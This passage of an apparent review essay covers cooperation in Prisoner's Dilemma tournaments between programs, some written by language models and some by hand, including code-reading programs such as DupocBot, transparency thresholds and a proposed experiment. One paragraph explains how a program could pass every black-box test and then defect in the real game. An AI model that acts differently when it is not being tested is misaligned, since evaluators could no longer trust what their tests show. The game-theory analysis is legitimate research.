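Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using 500 runs per condition. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) added models from four Chinese laboratories. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, in per cent, averaged over the three prompt styles.

| Model | Balanced start | Balanced, with noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with noise |
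|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 15 | 22 | 50 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 23 | 42 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 27 | 34 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 32 | 48 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 33 | 53 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 23 | 32 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 40 | 43 | 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 9 | 35 | 33 | 67 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11 | 28 | 37 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17 | 37 | 57 | 73 |
| Average | 13 | 30 | 43 | 65 |
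| Chance alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without noise, aggression did worse than chance from a balanced start for every model and every prompt style. With noise, the averages were close to chance. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a program can't distinguish a deliberate defection from an accidental one. Noise also shrinks the differences in score that selection acts on. Two tit-for-tat programs that start by cooperating keep retaliating for each other's accidents and average 2.25 points per round instead of 3. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refined programs, the aggressive and cooperative attitudes earned within about 1% of each other in a balanced noisy population, and the three attitudes took over in 37%, 34% and 29% of runs.

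Zúñiga Bolívar's headline measure is how often the cooperative attitude was the most frequent winner. The May study found this in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and the August study in 6 of 12. That looks like a large difference between Western and Chinese models, but it mostly reflects near-ties between cooperative and neutral programs that behave alike. The August study had GPT-5.4 Mini translate all strategies into code, whereas in May each provider's own model did this. When Zúñiga Bolívar had another model translate 8 of every 75 strategies again, the Chinese count rose from 6 to 9, while the share of aggressive takeovers moved by no more than four percentage points. (The August paper gives the Western count as 9 of 12, although the May paper has 10.)

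Differences between individual models are harder to dismiss. With the Default prompt and a balanced start, aggression took over in 9% of runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1% for Qwen3-Max. But all 500 runs in a condition reuse the same 75 programs, so more runs reduce the error from chance in the selection process but not the error from which programs a model happened to write. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore limits the conclusions to the programs tested.

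Aggressive programs that take over a population can still cooperate with each other. Self-criticism raised the rate of aggressive takeovers from a balanced start for all ten models, largely because it made the aggressive programs less hostile. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs earned 1.00 point per round against each other under the Default prompt and 2.43 after refinement. A population of the refined programs would get most of the gains from cooperation.

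Larger groups may cooperate less. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models again write fixed strategies as code, with a collective or a selfish attitude, but hundreds of anonymous agents play together. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, newer models lead to worse outcomes for the group in this setting. The group size or the different selection process could explain why this differs from the two-player results. A program in an anonymous crowd may be unable to punish a defector without also punishing everyone else, while in a two-player match it is obvious who defected.

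### Eight programs that read everything

One-shot games between programs with full access to each other's code are at the opposite extreme. Duclaux and colleagues study eight hand-written programs in such games. A program gets 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Running the proof searches would take far too long, so the researchers proved what each pair of programs does and used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the results.

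Some of the programs simulate their rival against a test opponent, while DupocBot and CupodBot search for proofs. The last two columns show what each program and DupocBot earn when they meet.

| Program | Rule | Earns | DupocBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the rival does to CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
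| DBot | Does the opposite of what the rival does to DefectBot | −1 | 3 |
| OBot | Cooperates if the rival cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | Defects if the rival cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if the rival cooperates with CooperateBot or a mirroring program | −1 | 3 |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it can prove that the rival cooperates | 2 | 2 |
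| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the rival defects | −1 | 3 |

Nothing earns more than 2 against DupocBot, so a player who faces it can't do better than submit a DupocBot too.

When players may choose among these programs at random, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. The middle group consists of a single mixture of CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6). The program on the left earns these points against the one at the top:

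| | CooperateBot | OBot | EBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| EBot | 3 | −1 | 2 |

EBot exploits CooperateBot, and OBot exploits EBot. With the weights above, each program averages 1.5 points, so neither player gains by switching programs. Both players cooperate when two CooperateBots meet (probability 1/4), when CooperateBot meets OBot (1/3), and when two EBots meet (1/36), for a total probability of 11/18.

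DupocBot would also earn exactly 1.5 points against this mixture. It earns 2 against copies of itself, while the mixture averages 5/6 of a point against DupocBot, so a few DupocBots could spread.

### Why full cooperation needs DupocBot

Every fully cooperative equilibrium mixes CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot or uses only some of them, and Duclaux and colleagues found that both players always choose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. The payoffs show where this number comes from. Let c, t and d be the probabilities of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. Each of them earns 2, so no other program may earn more than 2 against the mixture. Two programs set the limits:

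- DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against the others, so 3c ≤ 2.
- OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and nothing against DupocBot, so 2c + 3t ≤ 2.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the second condition gives d ≥ (1 − c)/3. The first condition means c is at most 2/3, so d is at least 1/9.

Without DupocBot, the remaining seven programs have no fully cooperative equilibrium, even though most of them inspect their rival. OBot earns more than 2 against any mixture of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot, except pure CooperateBot, which DefectBot exploits. To make switching to OBot unprofitable, both players would therefore have to include OBot or CupodBot in their mixtures. But OBot cooperates only with CooperateBot in this set, and two CupodBots defect against each other. Seeing the rival's code is therefore not enough to sustain full cooperation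 here unless at least one program uses it well.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues then applied the replicator equation, under which programs that earn more than average become more common, to 1,000 random starting populations. All reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived, since all three programs earn the same once everyone cooperates.

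The sampling method mostly produced mixed starting populations. All possible combinations of the eight shares were equally likely, so the chance of a start with more than 90% DefectBots was one in ten million. The result therefore doesn't cover the case where a few newcomers enter a population of defectors.

The theory still favours DupocBot in that case, but only slowly. Suppose DupocBots have a share x of the population and the rest are DefectBots and OBots. DupocBot earns points only when it meets another DupocBot, and its share grows at the rate

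dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x).

While the share is small, it grows in proportion to its square, so spreading from a starting share x takes about 1/(2x) units of time. Starting from one in a million, that is about 500,000 units. In a finite population, a share that small might well die out by chance.

Two checks produced such populations. In the first, the researchers added two "troll" programs. One, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with every program except an exact copy of DupocBot. Against it, DefectBot earns 3 points and DupocBot earns nothing, so DupocBot can become extremely rare before the trolls disappear. With these ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the other 25 were still defecting when the simulation ended at time one billion.

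The researchers then added CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its rival's, and a counterpart that searches for a reason to defect. With these twelve programs, every population cooperated again. CIMCIC behaves like DupocBot against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot, which looks for one exact text, doesn't recognise it. Writing the same policy in a second way therefore protected it from DupocTrollBot.

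The second check concerns an unsolved question about proof length. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation will fail. It could do so by going through every possible proof, but that would far exceed the permitted length, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. The same problem arises with EBot. The main results assume that DupocBot finds no proof and defects. If it does find one, both players cooperate in these two pairings, and 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation. The other 4.1% are still defecting at the end. Two further partly cooperative equilibria also appear, but no population reaches them.

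### Acting on a belief about the rival

Between these extremes, a program may know something about its rival without seeing its exact code. One version of DupocBot acts on probabilities, and Duclaux and colleagues extend this approach to all eight programs. Each program receives a belief, which gives a probability for each possible rival. It cooperates if the rivals it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, the program's caution.

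The belief gives higher probabilities to programs that resemble the actual rival. If the rival is p, the probability of program q is proportional to

e^(−distance(p, q)/T).

The temperature T controls how vague the belief about the rival's program is. At T = 0 the belief puts all its probability on the rival's actual program, and at infinite T all programs are equally likely. The researchers measure the distance between two programs either by how many of the eight opponents the programs treat differently or by how many edits turn one program's code into the other's.

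With the first kind of distance, T = 1 gives these results:

| Program | Actual rival | Total probability of programs it would cooperate with | Move if α = 0.7 | Move if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | DupocBot | 77% | Cooperate | Defect |
| DupocBot | DefectBot | 4% | Defect | Defect |
| TitForTatBot | TitForTatBot | 86% | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| TitForTatBot | OBot | 76% | Cooperate | Defect |

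Partial visibility can change which program sustains cooperation. With a caution of 0.8, DupocBot defects even against its own copy because its belief about the rival's code is too uncertain. TitForTatBot cooperates with its copy but defects against OBot, because OBot resembles DefectBot and TitForTatBot's belief is too uncertain for it to cooperate. Under full visibility, OBot exploits TitForTatBot. Two TitForTatBots are therefore in equilibrium here, but not under full visibility.

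### When information makes no difference

Information about the rival matters only if it helps predict what the rival will do. This is why a program game reduces to its base game when players can deviate undetectably. The rival's program receives the same input after such a deviation, so it makes the same move. In an equilibrium, each player's move must therefore be a best reply to the rival's move, as in the base game.

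Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If a rival knows only how your program behaves on test inputs, you can submit a program that passes every test and defects in the real game. The tests deter this only if the program can't tell the real game from a test.

### Cooperation at each level of transparency

To compare different kinds of beliefs, Duclaux and colleagues define a transparency level t, the fraction of the uncertainty about the rival's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so a level of 0.48 removes 1.44 bits, about as much as narrowing eight candidates to three. The researchers raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

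| Caution α | Distance by behaviour | Distance by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels, and none did below them. Nearly all of those below ended in mutual defection, which is an equilibrium at every level. With a caution of 0.8 and distance measured by behaviour, the outcome switches from complete defection at a level of 0.47 to complete cooperation at 0.48.

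However, when distance was measured by behaviour, populations never settled in three narrow ranges below the threshold: t = 0.03 at caution 0.7, t = 0.13 to 0.15 at caution 0.8, and t = 0.34 to 0.37 at caution 0.9. They cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and cooperated mutually in about 20% of encounters on average. Under the other assumption about proof length, there is no single threshold at the higher caution levels. Cooperative equilibria appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return as it rises further.

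The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Cooperation breaks down at low transparency because these programs add up probabilities and compare the total with a fixed cutoff. By the formula above, the actual rival is the most probable program unless the temperature is infinite. A program that assumed it was facing the most probable candidate would therefore identify its rival correctly at every transparency level above zero. A better rule for using the same beliefs could sustain cooperation with much less transparency.

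### Why the results don't form one scale

It is tempting to line these studies up from no visibility to full visibility and read off the effect. But they differ in almost everything else:

| | Willis and colleagues, and the extensions | Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the programs | Ten language models | Kimi K2 | People |
| What a program sees | Past moves | Past moves and the rival's code | The rival's code, or a belief about it |
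| Rounds per match | 1,000 | 10 or 50 | 1 |
| Payoffs | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 0, −1 |
| What selection acts on | Three attitudes, 12 players | Three instructions, infinite population | Eight programs, infinite population |

The number of rounds alone can change whether programs cooperate when they have no information about the rival's code. Populations always defect in the one-shot game of Duclaux and colleagues, but most of those that start from a balanced mix end up cooperating in the 1,000-round game of Willis and colleagues. Over that many rounds, the rival's past moves give a program nearly all the protection it needs. A one-shot game has no past moves, so visible code should matter most in short matches.

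The conditions for full cooperation also depend on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploiting a cooperator earns 2 points more than cooperating, instead of 1. The two conditions become c ≤ 1/2 and c + 2t ≤ 1, and the smallest possible share of DupocBot rises from 1/9 to 1/4.

The biggest gap is that no one has measured how often a language model would write anything like DupocBot, which Duclaux and colleagues included in all four sets of programs they tested. A model could hardly do so in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, because programs had no tool for searching proofs or running their rival. Tests of hand-written programs show what visible code makes possible, but give little evidence of how far models would take advantage of it.

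Duclaux and colleagues isolate the effect of visibility for their own programs by changing only the transparency level. But they use the same programs at every level, and a model that knew how much of the rival's code its program would be able to read could write a different program.

### An experiment that would isolate visibility

For programs written by models, a controlled experiment would vary the two kinds of code reading separately and keep everything else the same:

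| | Program receives the rival's current code | Program receives an empty text |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the rival's previous code | Both kinds of reading, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games | Between-round reading only |
| Model receives only the results | Run-time reading only | No code reading |

The model, its instructions, the payoffs, the number of meta-rounds and the available tools would be the same in all four conditions. The prompt would state truthfully what the program will receive, so that the model can plan for it. All programs would need a safe way to run their rival's code, because otherwise the experiment might only show that keyword searches help little. In the CodeClash test, Yang and colleagues similarly varied whether players could read their rival's code between rounds, but the players had nothing to cooperate on.

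Each condition would need both one-round and ten-round matches. In one-round matches, any cooperation that depends on reading the rival's code at run time should disappear when the program receives an empty text instead. Models could still reward and punish each other from one meta-round to the next, which could sustain cooperation even when the code is hidden. To prevent this, each model should meet a new partner in every meta-round and receive that partner's previous code where the condition allows it.

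The main measure would be the rate of mutual cooperation in the last few meta-rounds. The final programs should also play DefectBot and CooperateBot to test whether their cooperation is conditional. To test intermediate levels of visibility, the program could receive its rival's real code with a known probability and a random other program's code otherwise.

Each group of interacting models should count as one observation. Suppose half of the groups cooperate in one condition and 70% in another. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 93 groups per condition. With eight conditions (the four in the table, each with two match lengths), groups of four models and ten meta-rounds, the experiment needs about 30,000 programs. Zúñiga Bolívar paid $39.90 for 1,800 strategies. At that price the programs would cost about $660, though prompts that include other programs' code would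 raise the cost.
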